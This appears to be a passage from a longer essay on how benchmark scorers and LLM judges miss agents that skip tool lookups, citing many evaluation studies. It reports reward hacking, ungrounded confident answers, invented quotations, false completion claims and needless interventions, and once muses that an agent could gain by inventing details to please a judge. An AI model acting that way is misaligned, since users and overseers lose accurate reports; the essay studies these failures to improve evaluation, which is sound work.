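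*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) examines how fluent reasoning affects LLM judges. Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. The judges then decided whether each answer was correct, first from the answer alone and then with the model's reasoning. For three of the judges, the table shows how many answers each accepted.

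| Judge | Accepted, answer only | Accepted, answer and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% |

The reasoning misled the weakest of these judges but helped the strongest, whose verdicts were correct 84.0% of the time with the reasoning and 75.8% without it. But when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote both the answers and the reasoning, every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more answers after reading the reasoning.

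To isolate fluency, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the length of Earth's orbit, at the start of the reasoning. On a separate set of answers, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% and Qwen3-8B's from 91.0% to 61.0%. Nothing else in the answers or reasoning changed, so the inserted sentences must have caused the drop. The test is somewhat crude because a reader could reasonably distrust an argument that begins with irrelevant facts. The judges also had to give a verdict without first working through the question in writing, which may have made them easier to sway.

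Judges can prefer a spoken answer with richer content even when it is no longer than the alternative. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), five judges compared pairs of audio clips with the same meaning, one concise and one richer in content. They preferred the richer clip 71% of the time on average, compared with 55% for human listeners. Padding or repeating the concise clip didn't make it win, and the judges still preferred the richer clip when both were equally long. The preference became inconsistent when the judges scored clips one at a time. If judges of written advice behave similarly, an agent may benefit from inventing plausible details about candles, music and bedtimes when a judge compares several routines, as the smart-home judge did.

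### How using tools can lower the score

The premise that tools add a risk of visible failure is the most open to challenge. Most newer models in *SMH-Bench* did no worse with tools than with a summary of the home. An agent whose lookup fails can also fall back on the generic routine it would have written anyway. In that case *b* equals *q*, and the condition for skipping to win reduces to

*q* > *a*.

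The reliability of retrieval no longer matters. With *b* = 0.80 in the evening-routine example, using tools scores 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.835, which beats 0.80. The example therefore depends on a failed lookup leaving the agent worse off than no lookup.

Kumar and colleagues found that their two agents were less accurate with irrelevant text (20.0% and 20.4%) than with no text (31.6% and 44.6%). An agent that retrieves the wrong record may likewise do worse than one that retrieves nothing.

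The procedure of calling tools can also make a model less accurate. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave three models arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant text, with and without a calculator. GPT-4.1-mini solved 90.7% by reasoning alone, 48.8% with a dummy calculator that returned nothing useful, and 76.6% with a working one. Across the three models, using tools lowered accuracy by a net 14 to 33 percentage points.

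On questions that required combining facts from several passages, the net loss was only 0.6 to 2.5 points. That task is closer to looking up household records than arithmetic is, so the arithmetic results probably overstate the risk for Tom's assistant. In both tests, the prompt already contained all the necessary facts, so the tools weren't essential, but Tom's assistant needs its tools to learn about the humidifier.

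A model can do worse merely because a tool is available. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) describes questions that a model answers correctly by itself but fails to answer when it has a related tool that it doesn't need. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope increased the share of questions answered by up to 45.6 percentage points, but it also discouraged some necessary calls.

The scorer may also penalise an agent for saying that its advice is untested. Suppose the assistant tries to read the appliance records, gets an error and tells Tom that its routine is untested. The routine is no worse than one from an agent that never looked, but a judge that favours confident wording may score it lower. This would make *b* smaller than *q* even if the failed lookup did not affect the quality of the advice.

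### Which scoring changes reverse the open case

The most direct change is to let the scorer check the routine against the household's records. Suppose it then rejects a share *s* of the uninformed answers it used to accept, whether the agent skipped the lookup or tried and failed. Answers based on successful lookups keep their acceptance rate of 0.85. The scores become

- 0.80(1 − *s*) without tools, and
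- 0.595 + 0.15(1 − *s*) with tools.

Using tools scores higher than skipping the data once *s*, the share of uninformed answers the scorer catches, exceeds about 8.5%. If the scorer catches half of them, skipping scores 0.40 and using tools scores 0.67. Even a mediocre check would be enough in this example, because skipping had only a small lead.

Rewarding honesty about failed lookups would also encourage tool use. If the scorer gave enough credit to a routine that states which records the agent couldn't read, *b* would rise above about 0.68, the point where using tools scores higher than skipping them.

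A bonus for making a tool call would not work, because an agent could fetch any record, ignore it and write the generic routine. The bonus would be added to its 0.80, and it would still score higher than an agent that relied on the data.

Research on rubrics suggests that a scorer needs access to the evidence and explicit rules about what it allows. For *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to write scoring rubrics for questions that the supplied documents couldn't settle. Another model then tried to write high-scoring answers. Although the rubric writers had seen all the evidence, an unsupported answer scored at least as high as an honest one on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubric. This happened on 36% to 98% of 45 harder tasks, but on none of those 45 when the rubrics spelled out what the evidence did and didn't allow.

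These results come from deliberate attacks, so ordinary answers would exploit the rubrics less often. The rates also depend heavily on how the researchers verified the answers. For one model's rubrics on the harder tasks, the measured rate ranged from 33% to 76% depending on the verification set-up.

### A related argument about guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about closed questions. It argues that models keep producing confident falsehoods partly because most benchmarks reward guessing. Under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" scores 0 points, while a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, so guessing never lowers the expected score and usually raises it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

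Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model so in advance. If the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), a guess earns

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula), and a model gains by answering only if it is more than 75% sure.

Kalai and colleagues compare guessing with admitting ignorance, while the argument about open tasks compares skipping the data with looking it up. On the thermostat question, an agent that hasn't read the record scores 0.05 by guessing and 0 by admitting that it doesn't know, but an agent that uses its tools scores 0.68. Right-or-wrong grading therefore rewards guessing over admitting ignorance, but still strongly rewards looking up the data. The two arguments overlap when a lookup fails, and Kalai and colleagues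 note that right-or-wrong grading then rewards guessing for models with search tools too.

A grader that has every correct answer still rewards guessing, because some guesses are right. But skipping the data on an open task earns credit because the scorer accepts answers it would reject if it had more information. Kalai and colleagues explicitly leave such cases out of their model, noting under the heading "latent context" that some errors can't be judged from the prompt and response alone.

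A penalty for errors only helps if the scorer can recognise them, so their penalty wouldn't make using tools score higher than skipping the data on the open task. If every rejected answer loses *k* points, skipping scores 0.80 − 0.20*k* and using tools scores 0.745 − 0.255*k*. Skipping stays ahead however large *k* is, because the scorer rejects its answers less often.

### What a score rewards and what a model learns

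The formula shows which behaviour would score higher, but not whether a model behaves that way. Taking a benchmark doesn't change a model, so a high score for skipping the data can affect its behaviour only if developers train it on that score or a similar one, or use the score to choose which version to release.

The link is closest when an LLM judge supplies the reward during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as

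score = true quality + bias + noise,

where the bias covers things like a taste for long or self-praising answers. Training raises the total, and it can do so by raising the bias instead of the quality. None of the training studies below used open recommendations with records to look up, but they show models learning closely related habits.

*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model rewarded only for correct answers about images often skipped its tools and guessed. With an added reward for using tools, the model made more calls, but many were redundant, and it often answered before calling the tools.

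*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in search agents rewarded for well-formed tool calls and correct final answers. The agents learned to make calls whose results didn't influence their reasoning. The paper argues that this is easier with search than with code, because a failed calculation usually produces an error or a wrong value, whereas an agent can ignore a retrieved document without any visible sign. Both studies trained on questions with correct answers, so even a closed task can teach a model to neglect its tools when it can get the answer another way.

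An agent can also earn the same reward whether or not it is honest. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two training runs in which an agent tried to deliver audio clips without permission and the tool refused. In one run the agent apologised, and in the other it claimed to have delivered the clips. In both runs the agent later got permission and delivered them. Both runs received the full reward because the program checked only the final state.

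*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) gives the clearest result for open answers. It trained small models to answer science questions, with an LLM judge scoring each answer against a rubric. One model was trained first on examples written to satisfy the rubrics and then on the judge's scores. Its answers increasingly stated that they met the criteria instead of meeting them. When asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, the model described a derivation, stated that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric, and received a perfect score. A model with a different first stage of training worked through the mathematics and scored 0.648.

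By the end of training, a phrase search flagged claims of compliance in 75.2% of the first model's answers and 1.7% of the second model's. The researchers then told the same judge to regrade the flagged answers without giving credit for mere claims of compliance. The first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second model's from 0.894 to 0.889. The models had learned, from a judge's scores alone, that an answer can score well without the content it claims to have. They didn't learn to skip a lookup, because they had no tools or records to consult.

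## Whether the cause is initiative, open answers or the scoring method

The reactive and proactive tasks in the smart-home study, *PersonalHomeBench*, differ in how open their answers are and how they are scored. The study also associates proactive tasks with acting without explicit prompts. If failures are harder to see on proactive tasks, the cause could be initiative (the agent has to find the task itself), the openness of the answers, or the scoring method. Other benchmarks combine these properties differently, so they can help separate the three explanations.

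### Four combinations of initiative and openness

In τ-bench, simulated customers ask an airline or an online shop to change a booking or an order. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines how τ-bench scores agents. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company where the agent has to find an employee's unfinished work and then do it. *Claw-Anything* (2026) simulates months of a person's digital life, and some of its tasks call for recommendations nobody requested. Together with the smart-home planning task, these benchmarks cover all four combinations.

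| | The result can be checked exactly | Many answers are acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| The user states the task | τ-bench compares the final database with the correct one. This exposes wrong changes but hides an agent that did nothing when nothing should change. | In smart-home planning, an LLM judge ranks the plans. This exposes plans that seem to suit the residents badly but hides steps that the home's software would reject. |
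| The agent has to find the task | *AutoBuddy* compares the workspace before and after the agent's work. This exposes false claims of completion, but the end-to-end score hides unnecessary work. | *Claw-Anything* combines rules with an LLM judge, using graders written with full knowledge of the simulated world. This exposes irrelevant recommendations but may reject good ones that the grader did not anticipate. |

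Initiative is a matter of degree, because the test software always starts the run. The agent in *AutoBuddy* has instructions to look for unfinished work, but nobody tells it what that work is. An agent described as "proactive" may still be responding to a request. *π-Bench* (2026) uses the word for its agents, but every session begins with an incomplete request from the user.

### Finding a hidden problem at work

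*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, October 2025) introduces a benchmark called PROBE. It has 1,000 simulated workplace situations, each with about 80 emails, calendar entries and other documents. Each set of documents contains a problem that the user hasn't mentioned, such as an overdue review. The model has to pick out the relevant documents, describe the problem and choose the one action, out of about 25, that solves it.

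GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 tied for the best end-to-end result, with an average score of 40%. That score includes half credit for a correct action with some details missing, so neither model fully solved more than 40% of the problems. On average across five models, 73.8% of the failed problem descriptions had the wrong root cause, including cases where the model never found the cause.

Some of the difficulty may come from the answer key. Three people worked on shortened versions without the irrelevant documents, and they still averaged only 0.67 for choosing the action.

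PROBE also shows how much the result depends on which part of the answer an evaluator scores. The first column below is F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when an answer includes the relevant documents and leaves out the others. An LLM judge that was given the correct answer scored the descriptions. For the last column, a program checked the choice of action and the judge checked the action's details.

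| Model | Finding the documents | Describing the problem | Choosing the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

GPT-4.1-mini found far fewer of the relevant documents than GPT-5 and scored half as much for its actions, but an evaluator who scored only the descriptions would rate it as highly. Pasternak and colleagues call this being "right for the wrong reasons." The simulated user's profile, which lists typical difficulties at work, may have helped GPT-4.1-mini guess the problem.

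However, an answer needed more than plausibility to score well. DeepSeek-R1 described the problems in generic terms and scored only 0.04. So a judge that has the correct answer can reject generic text that might satisfy a judge without it.

These models had all the documents in the prompt. GPT-5-mini did nearly as well as GPT-5 in that setting, but it scored at most 0.11 for choosing the action when it had to search for the documents with tools. The failure was obvious even though nobody had told the agent what to look for.

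### Deciding whether to act at all

Every situation in PROBE contains a problem, so the model never has to decide whether to leave the user alone. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests that decision on a simulated Android phone. In 64 proactive tasks, the agent sees the user's past activity, the time, the place and the screen, and can act, ask first or stay silent. In one successful run, the agent noticed a suspicious text message, blocked the sender and reported the message as spam.

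Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall result in this April 2026 study. It completed 84.4% of the easy proactive tasks and 53.1% of the hard ones. The researchers sorted its failures by cause:

- 60% were interventions that the user didn't need.
- 20% were failures to act when action was needed.
- 15% were mistakes in operating the phone.
- 5% were attempts to continue after the user had refused.

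The success rates correspond to 27 and 17 successes out of 32 tasks each, leaving 20 failures. The 60% is therefore 12 failures by one model, too few to establish a general rate for agents. Still, all of these failures were visible because the benchmark specified when the agent should act.

Staying silent can also earn credit without any understanding of the user. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 65.6% of both the easy and the hard proactive tasks, but on no more than 9.3% of requests that depended on the user's preferences. The larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B stayed silent in 73.7% of the cases where it should have, but acted in only 31.8% of the cases where it should have acted. *KnowU-Bench* reports these rates separately, which makes the imbalance visible. The eleven models it tested don't include a program that always stays silent, so it's unclear how much of an overall score inactivity alone would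 earn.

### Missed work and unnecessary work

*AutoBuddy*, from November 2026, tests 17 models on 120 tasks. The agent reads an employee's mail, chats, calendar and files, lists the work the employee still has to do, and then carries it out. Programs do all the scoring. A listed task counts as found if it cites the message or record containing the request.

A program scores the work itself by comparing the workspace before and after the task. In 27.5% of the tasks it attempted, GPT-5.4-mini reported that it had finished but had made no relevant change. A judge that read only the report might have accepted it, but the comparison showed that the required change was missing.

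The end-to-end scores ranged from 0.234 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.698 for Claude Opus 5.5. Weak models often overlooked tasks, while the strongest models found most tasks but made mistakes doing them. GPT-6.1-Sol found 98.9% of the tasks, more than any other model, but came seventh overall. It stopped to ask a question or reported that it was blocked in 41.0% of the tasks it attempted.

A separate discovery score penalises both missed tasks and invented ones. The end-to-end score penalises only missed tasks, because the agent carries out only the listed tasks that match real ones. It is approximately

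end-to-end score = share of real tasks found × average score for doing them.

For Grok 4.7, this gives 0.941 × 0.676 = 0.636, almost exactly the published 0.635. That score put it fourth, even though it treated an average of 68 finished requests per run as unfinished. DeepSeek V4 Pro came sixth, although of the finished requests it listed, it treated 99% as unfinished. By the discovery score, Grok 4.7 came fourteenth and DeepSeek V4 Pro thirteenth.

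The researchers acknowledge that the agents' redundant work "costs them nothing on the graded tasks." In a real company, the same habit might lead an agent to send a second invoice or rewrite an approved report. An exact check can therefore miss a harmful failure if the final score doesn't include it.

### Unprompted recommendations with a strict grader

*Claw-Anything*, from May 2026, is the most important test of the original claim because it includes recommendations that are both unprompted and open. The agent can consult a simulated person's email, calendar, activity logs and many other services, which together hold about 190,000 words per task. On some tasks, it has to check this material and recommend something useful without being asked.

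The pass rate was 25.9% on reactive tasks and 6.7% on proactive ones. The paper doesn't name the model behind this comparison. Across all 200 tasks, the best model, GPT-5.5, passed 34.5%. The gap between reactive and proactive tasks suggests that initiative makes a task harder, although the proactive tasks may differ in other ways too. The scorer reported a failure on more than 90% of proactive tasks, so the gap isn't evidence that initiative hides failures.

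Those failures were visible because of how the researchers built the graders. A language model wrote each grader and was given full information about the simulated world, but none of the irrelevant material that the agent had to search through. People then checked all the tasks. An agent passes if it reaches the correct outcome by any route, and a wrong outcome scores far below the pass mark.

Under this kind of scoring, an agent could not pass by giving a plausible answer from general knowledge. On tasks that needed the activity logs, the pass rate fell from 21.0% to 0 when the researchers removed the logs. On tasks that needed several services, it fell from 24.0% to 0 when they removed the necessary tools. These results don't separate proactive from reactive tasks.

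Strict grading can fail useful answers on open tasks. Suppose the expected answer for Ines and Tom's flat is a warning about a scented candle, and the assistant suggests repairing the humidifier instead. That suggestion is useful, but it could be marked wrong. Some of the 93.3% of proactive runs that failed may have contained good advice that didn't match the expected answer.

### How doing nothing can pass a closed task

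In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues reported that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench and 6.0% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed slightly fewer of the airline tasks, 35%.

The explanation is that some customers ask for things that the company's rules forbid:

1. A customer asks the agent to cancel a flight and refund a ticket that isn't refundable.
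2. A good agent looks up the booking, finds that the ticket isn't refundable and refuses.
3. The correct final database is therefore identical to the initial one.
4. An agent that never replies also leaves the database unchanged.
5. The scoring program requires no particular words in the reply to these requests, so it passes both agents.

Repeating the test doesn't lower the score of the agent that does nothing, because it passes the same tasks every time and still scores 38%. An ordinary agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time, so its score drops if it has to succeed on every attempt.

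Zhu and colleagues also tested an agent that outputs the entire database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. The extra passes came from questions where the scoring program only checked whether the reply contained certain text from the database. This agent does provide the data, but the customer has to find the answer in it.

The failure of the agent that does nothing is easy to miss in these tasks, even though they are closed and scored by a program. The smart-home study's argument implies that it should be visible, because the agent has skipped every lookup. The failure would be just as easy to miss in Tom's flat if he asked for a heating setting that the household's rules forbid and the scorer checked only whether the thermostat had changed.

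### Other failures that exact checks miss

τ-bench's scoring can also miss failures by agents that do complete the task. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) checked whether agents had followed the company's rules, informed the customer correctly and based their statements on data they had seen. In between 27% and 78% of the runs reported as successes, the agent broke at least one requirement, and the ranking of the models changed once the researchers excluded those runs.

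*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found procedural violations in 48 of 58 runs (83%) by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had perfect scores on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. One common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which doesn't necessarily affect the outcome, so the 83% can't be read as a rate of serious violations or ungrounded answers.

The database check catches the false successes that Advani studied, but it misses these hidden violations because they leave the database correct.

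A scorer can also accept a wrong answer even when it has the right one for comparison. Zhu and colleagues describe a question in WebArena, a benchmark for using websites, about how long a walk followed by a drive would take. The stored answer was 63 minutes. The agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and an LLM judge accepted it.

Scoring programs make similar mistakes when they test too few cases. KernelBench tests whether models can write fast code for graphics chips. Its tests varied the input numbers but not the size or layout of the data, and Zhu and colleagues estimated that this inflated the share of model-written programs marked correct by 31 percentage points.

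### Which explanation fits best

Of the three possible causes, initiative explains the least about why benchmarks reward answers that ignore the data. PROBE, KnowU-Bench and AutoBuddy all require some initiative, and their scoring still exposes many failures. In τ-bench, the customer states every request, yet an agent can pass without reading any of them.

Initiative does make some failures harder for users to notice. If the agent never mentions the broken humidifier, Tom has no bad advice to question and may not realise that the agent missed anything. A benchmark can count that omission only if it has a record of what the agent should have found, so a complete answer key is especially important for tasks the agent starts itself.

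Openness explains more, but there are counterexamples in both directions. The do-nothing agent shows that a closed task can hide a failure, and *Claw-Anything* shows that a benchmark can detect failures on open recommendations. The smart-home study also applied an exact check, plan validity, to an open task and found plans that the home's software would mostly reject.

The scoring method fits the cases best. The strongest evidence comes from comparisons in which the runs stay the same and only the measure changes:

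| Runs | One measure | Another measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's smart-home plans, with tools | Most first places from the judge | About 3% of steps valid |
| GPT-4.1-mini in PROBE | Equal to GPT-5 in describing the problem | Half of GPT-5's score for choosing the action |
| Grok 4.7 in *AutoBuddy* | Fourth in the end-to-end ranking | Fourteenth in the discovery ranking |
| Successful runs in τ-bench | Correct final state | 27–78% break a requirement |

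Initiative can't explain these differences, because it is the same for both measures in each row. Openness can't explain most of them either. The PROBE comparison is less direct because it involves two parts of the same response, and a free description can vary more than a choice from a list.

The scoring explanation makes a prediction that the other two don't, although one could object that it is almost true by definition, since a hidden failure is one that the scorer missed. If scoring is the main cause, evaluators should be able to expose failures in existing runs without changing the task or the agent. The procedural checks on τ-bench exposed failures in this way.

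The evidence is still indirect because none of these studies varied initiative, openness and scoring separately, and they used different models and tasks. A controlled experiment would give the same agent the same household facts, with and without a request from Tom, and score each answer twice, once with access to those facts and once without.

Exact checks aren't always the better choice either. *KnowU-Bench* compared automatic scores for 26 runs with ratings by four human experts. Scores from rules combined with an LLM judge were closer to the experts' ratings than scores from rules alone. A program can confirm that Tom's assistant sent a message to Ines, but it is less suited to judging whether the tone was right.

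### What the original distinction gets right

Openness still matters because it affects which scoring methods are practical. An evaluator can score the thermostat question with one stored number. For the evening routine, the evaluator has to record the asthma and the broken humidifier, work out which advice they rule out, and still allow for many good routines. *Claw-Anything* had to simulate a person's whole digital environment before it could grade unprompted recommendations.

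An LLM judge takes much less work, and evaluators often choose one for this kind of task. *KnowU-Bench* lists the scoring methods of 13 earlier benchmarks and datasets for phone agents. LLM judges do some or all of the scoring in four of the six that cover personalised or proactive help, but in only two of the seven that test whether an agent can operate the phone. This small sample fits the pattern behind the smart-home claim. Recommendations are more likely to get a scorer that can miss a failure to use the data, although they don't require that kind of scorer.

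## Checking the record of tool calls

An evaluator who has kept the traces can look for grounding failures in runs that have already finished, on open tasks as well as closed ones. The check has four steps:

1. List the facts that a sound answer needs.
2. For each fact, list the calls that could supply it.
3. Check that at least one of those calls ran and returned the data.
4. Match each claim in the answer to a result.

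### Tom's evening routine, claim by claim

Suppose Tom's assistant suggests running the air purifier and the humidifier at nine, lighting a lavender candle, dimming the lights at ten and leaving phones outside the bedroom. Its trace contains four calls. `get_household_profile()` returned two ID numbers, and `get_household_member_info(...)` timed out. `get_owned_appliances()` returned the list of appliances, and `get_appliances(["air-purifier"])` showed that the purifier was working normally.

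| Advice | Fact it needs | Call that could supply it | What the trace contains | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the air purifier | It works | `get_appliances` | Normal operation | Supported |
| Run the humidifier | It works | `get_appliances` | No call for the humidifier | Unsupported |
| Light a lavender candle | Scents are safe for both residents | `get_household_member_info` | A timeout | Unsupported |
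| Dim the lights | The flat has smart lights | `get_owned_appliances` | Lights on the list | Supported |
| Leave phones outside | None | None | Nothing relevant | No lookup needed |

The table shows that two of the agent's five suggestions have no basis in the records, and those are the two that could go wrong. A count of calls or errors would still make the agent look fairly careful, because three of its four calls worked.

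The evaluator should list the facts that any routine needs, such as the residents' health, before reading the answer. If the assistant had suggested only music and dim lights, the evaluator could not have noticed the missing profiles from the claims in the answer.

The order of events matters too, because a lookup can't support an action that came before it. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated businesses, keeps messages, calls, results and confirmations in order, so its grader can check the sequence of required steps. The evaluator should also check the result of an action. If the assistant says it has dimmed the lights, for example, the evaluator should check whether they are dimmed. The judge in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses the trace to find what to investigate and checks it against the final state of the environment.

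### Auditing open answers

*AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar check to 230 real requests for financial analysis, none of which had a stored answer. It tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model and provides its tools. One language model split each of the 4,140 answers into claims, and another checked every claim in two ways.

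The auditor first looked in the trace for evidence supporting the claim. Tool results, retrieved text and calculations from figures in the trace counted as evidence, but the agent's own plans and reasoning did not. Otherwise, an agent could support a claim by having made it earlier. The auditor then checked whether reliable outside sources confirmed or contradicted the claim. A claim counted as hallucinated only if it had no support in the trace and outside evidence contradicted it.

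| Configuration | Answers with a hallucinated claim | Claims that were true but had no support in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on Codex CLI | 0.9% | 14.78% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Pi | 41.7% | 1.48% |

GPT-6 Astra's answers rarely contained a hallucinated claim, but about one claim in seven was true without having a source in the trace, which a fact-checker would have missed without seeing the trace. DeepSeek's agent ranked first of the 18 when the researchers scored answers only against a list of criteria, but fell to fourth once they deducted points for false claims. Financial experts compared pairs of answers that the two scores ranked differently, and they agreed with the score that included deductions in 66.1% of cases and with the criteria-only score in 19.9%.

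The audit also found cases where an agent had the data and contradicted it. Kimi K3 retrieved share prices that implied the toy company Pop Mart's stock had fallen about 17% since the start of the year, but reported a gain of 16.6%.

The audited score deducts nothing for true claims that have no support. Claude Opus 5.5 made no tool calls in 56.5% of its answers on Codex CLI and still scored 83.13 out of 100. On Pi, it made no calls in only 5.7% of its answers and scored 84.92. The two harnesses also differ in their instructions and tools, and some of the questions need only general knowledge, so this comparison can't measure the effect of skipping lookups. But it shows that an agent can score well on open financial questions while using its tools very little.

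In a sample of claims, the auditor agreed with experts 92.3% of the time about whether the trace supported each claim. The experts agreed with each other 93.1% of the time.

### A correct answer from an unopened datasheet

A full audit of claims takes a lot of work, but an evaluator needs only a few lines of code to check which tools ran. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, tried this check at the chipmaker Infineon, where agents extract values such as supply voltages from the datasheets of electronic components. Such agents are usually tested for fidelity, meaning that the extracted value matches the datasheet. During development, a Qwen model passed that test on every claim without opening a datasheet.

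The cause was a setting meant to keep the answers in a fixed format. Anthropic's models applied the format only to their final message, but the server that ran Qwen applied it from the first token, or unit of text, that the model produced. A tool call begins with a special token that the format didn't allow, so the server blocked it. Qwen couldn't read anything, but it still gave an answer in the required format and invented a quotation from the datasheet. The software reported no error. A person found the problem by reading a trace, and Ye and Lin fixed it by having the model submit its answer through a tool call.

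In a later code review, Ye and Lin discovered that the prompts from that period also leaked the correct values. The leak may explain how Qwen got every value right. After fixing it, they gave a newer Qwen version the questions without any datasheet, and it answered five, all incorrectly. Under the same conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 17 of 25 and got seven right, each with an invented quotation. A quotation in the answer is therefore poor evidence that the agent read the source.

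### Two rules that check which tools ran

Ye and Lin's benchmark has 37 claims, 25 about three sensors and 12 about a motor driver. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.6-27B attempted the 25 sensor claims three times each, and 207 of the 225 extractions passed the fidelity test. Two rules then looked for suspicious runs among those that had passed:

- Tool bypass: the agent made no call to navigate the datasheet.
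- Verification skipped: the agent navigated the datasheet but never searched its text or extracted a table.

Neither rule uses the extracted value. They flagged none of the 207 extractions, which suggests that they rarely raise false alarms. But those extractions repeat the same 25 claims, so they aren't 207 independent tests. If each claim counts as one test, the false alarm rate could be as high as about 11%.

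To test whether the rules catch real problems, Ye and Lin planted 50 faults. They ran Claude twice on each of the 25 claims, once without the navigation tools and once without the search and table tools, and set the extracted value to a correct one. The rules caught all 50 faults, and the fidelity test caught none.

The 50 out of 50 result was guaranteed, because the rules flag a missing tool call and the researchers had removed the tool. Similarly, a rule that flags routines with no call to `get_appliances` would catch every run in which `get_appliances` had been removed, but it would still pass an agent that checked the purifier and recommended the humidifier.

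Ye and Lin acknowledge this gap and demonstrate it with another test. They left all the tools in place but made them return either nothing or pages from the wrong datasheet. In 100 runs by Claude and GPT-5.1, the agents usually declined to answer. All eight answers they gave were incorrect, and six of those accurately reported what the wrong document said. The rules couldn't flag any of these runs, because the agents had made all the expected calls. Catching them requires comparing the answer with the right source, which is step 4 of the procedure.

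The rules have also had little use in practice. The live service has handled 126 jobs, but logging covered only 17 of them. At most 15 could have triggered a flag, and none did. A separate check could not find 17 of 84 extracted values in their source documents, but it raised no alarm because its programmers had set it to report only software errors. Ye and Lin recommend using such signals to send runs to a person for review, rather than to approve or reject them automatically.

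### Results that the agent never opened

A tool call can return the right data without the model seeing it. Many harnesses save long results to a file, which the agent has to open separately. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) studied this with a chemistry simulator and 158 multiple-choice questions. When the simulator's report arrived as a file with a table of contents, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open it in 42% to 60% of runs. Instead, they usually read another file that they had told the simulator to write.

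Both files came from the same simulation, but the agent's own file had more digits. In one run, the acidity was 2.751 in the report and 2.75065 in the agent's file. The agent used real data, but it wrongly chose 2.750 because it cut off the extra digits instead of rounding.

The simulator always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could re-run all 11,007 calls and check whether the agent in each run computed the right value, saw it, and answered with it. GPT-5.2 computed the value about as often when the report came as a file (62.5% of runs) as when it appeared in the conversation (65.0%). But once it had seen the value, it answered correctly in 82.4% of runs with the file, compared with 95.3% with the report in the conversation. Telling the agent to answer from the report raised this to 98.8%, while telling it to round correctly didn't help.

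For step 3, the evaluator should check both what the tool produced and what reached the assistant. If `get_appliances` saved the humidifier fault to a file that the assistant never opened, the assistant had no information about the fault.

### Counting only successes that followed the rules

Evaluators can also build the trace into the score. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas count a τ-bench run as a success only if it reaches the right result and passes six further checks:

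- The agent's actions followed the company's rules.
- It described those rules correctly.
- Its claims about its own actions matched its calls.
- It reported retrieved data accurately.
- It respected the customer's instructions.
- It answered the customer's questions.

Each check scores 1 or 0, and

gated success = success × check 1 × check 2 × … × check 6,

so a single failed check reduces the score for the run to 0. The last column below follows from the other two.

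| Model and tasks | Original success rate | Gated success rate | Successes that fail the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the retail tasks, Mistral beats Kimi under the original scoring but falls behind it under the gate. GPT-5 stays first in both sets of tasks, but it looks much less consistent because the share of retail tasks it completes in all four attempts falls from 58% to 24%.

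In one of GPT-5's airline runs, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the profile, which listed a regular membership, but still described the customer as a Gold member when it passed the case to a human. The database was correct and the required lookup was in the trace, so only comparing the agent's message with the lookup result could expose the error.

Grounding failures of this kind are a minority of the failures the gate catches. GPT-5 reported retrieved data accurately in 97% of its retail runs and 99% of its airline runs. Its violations more often concerned the company's rules. Mistral's figures were 59% and 45%, so misreported data was a much bigger problem for that model. The gate treats every violation as equally serious, whether the agent misstates a baggage allowance or makes an improper refund.

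GPT-5 was the judge for all six checks and also one of the models under test. The researchers read all 131 airline successes it flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them in each model's runs. That review can't show how many violations GPT-5 missed.

### Using logs to check the tasks

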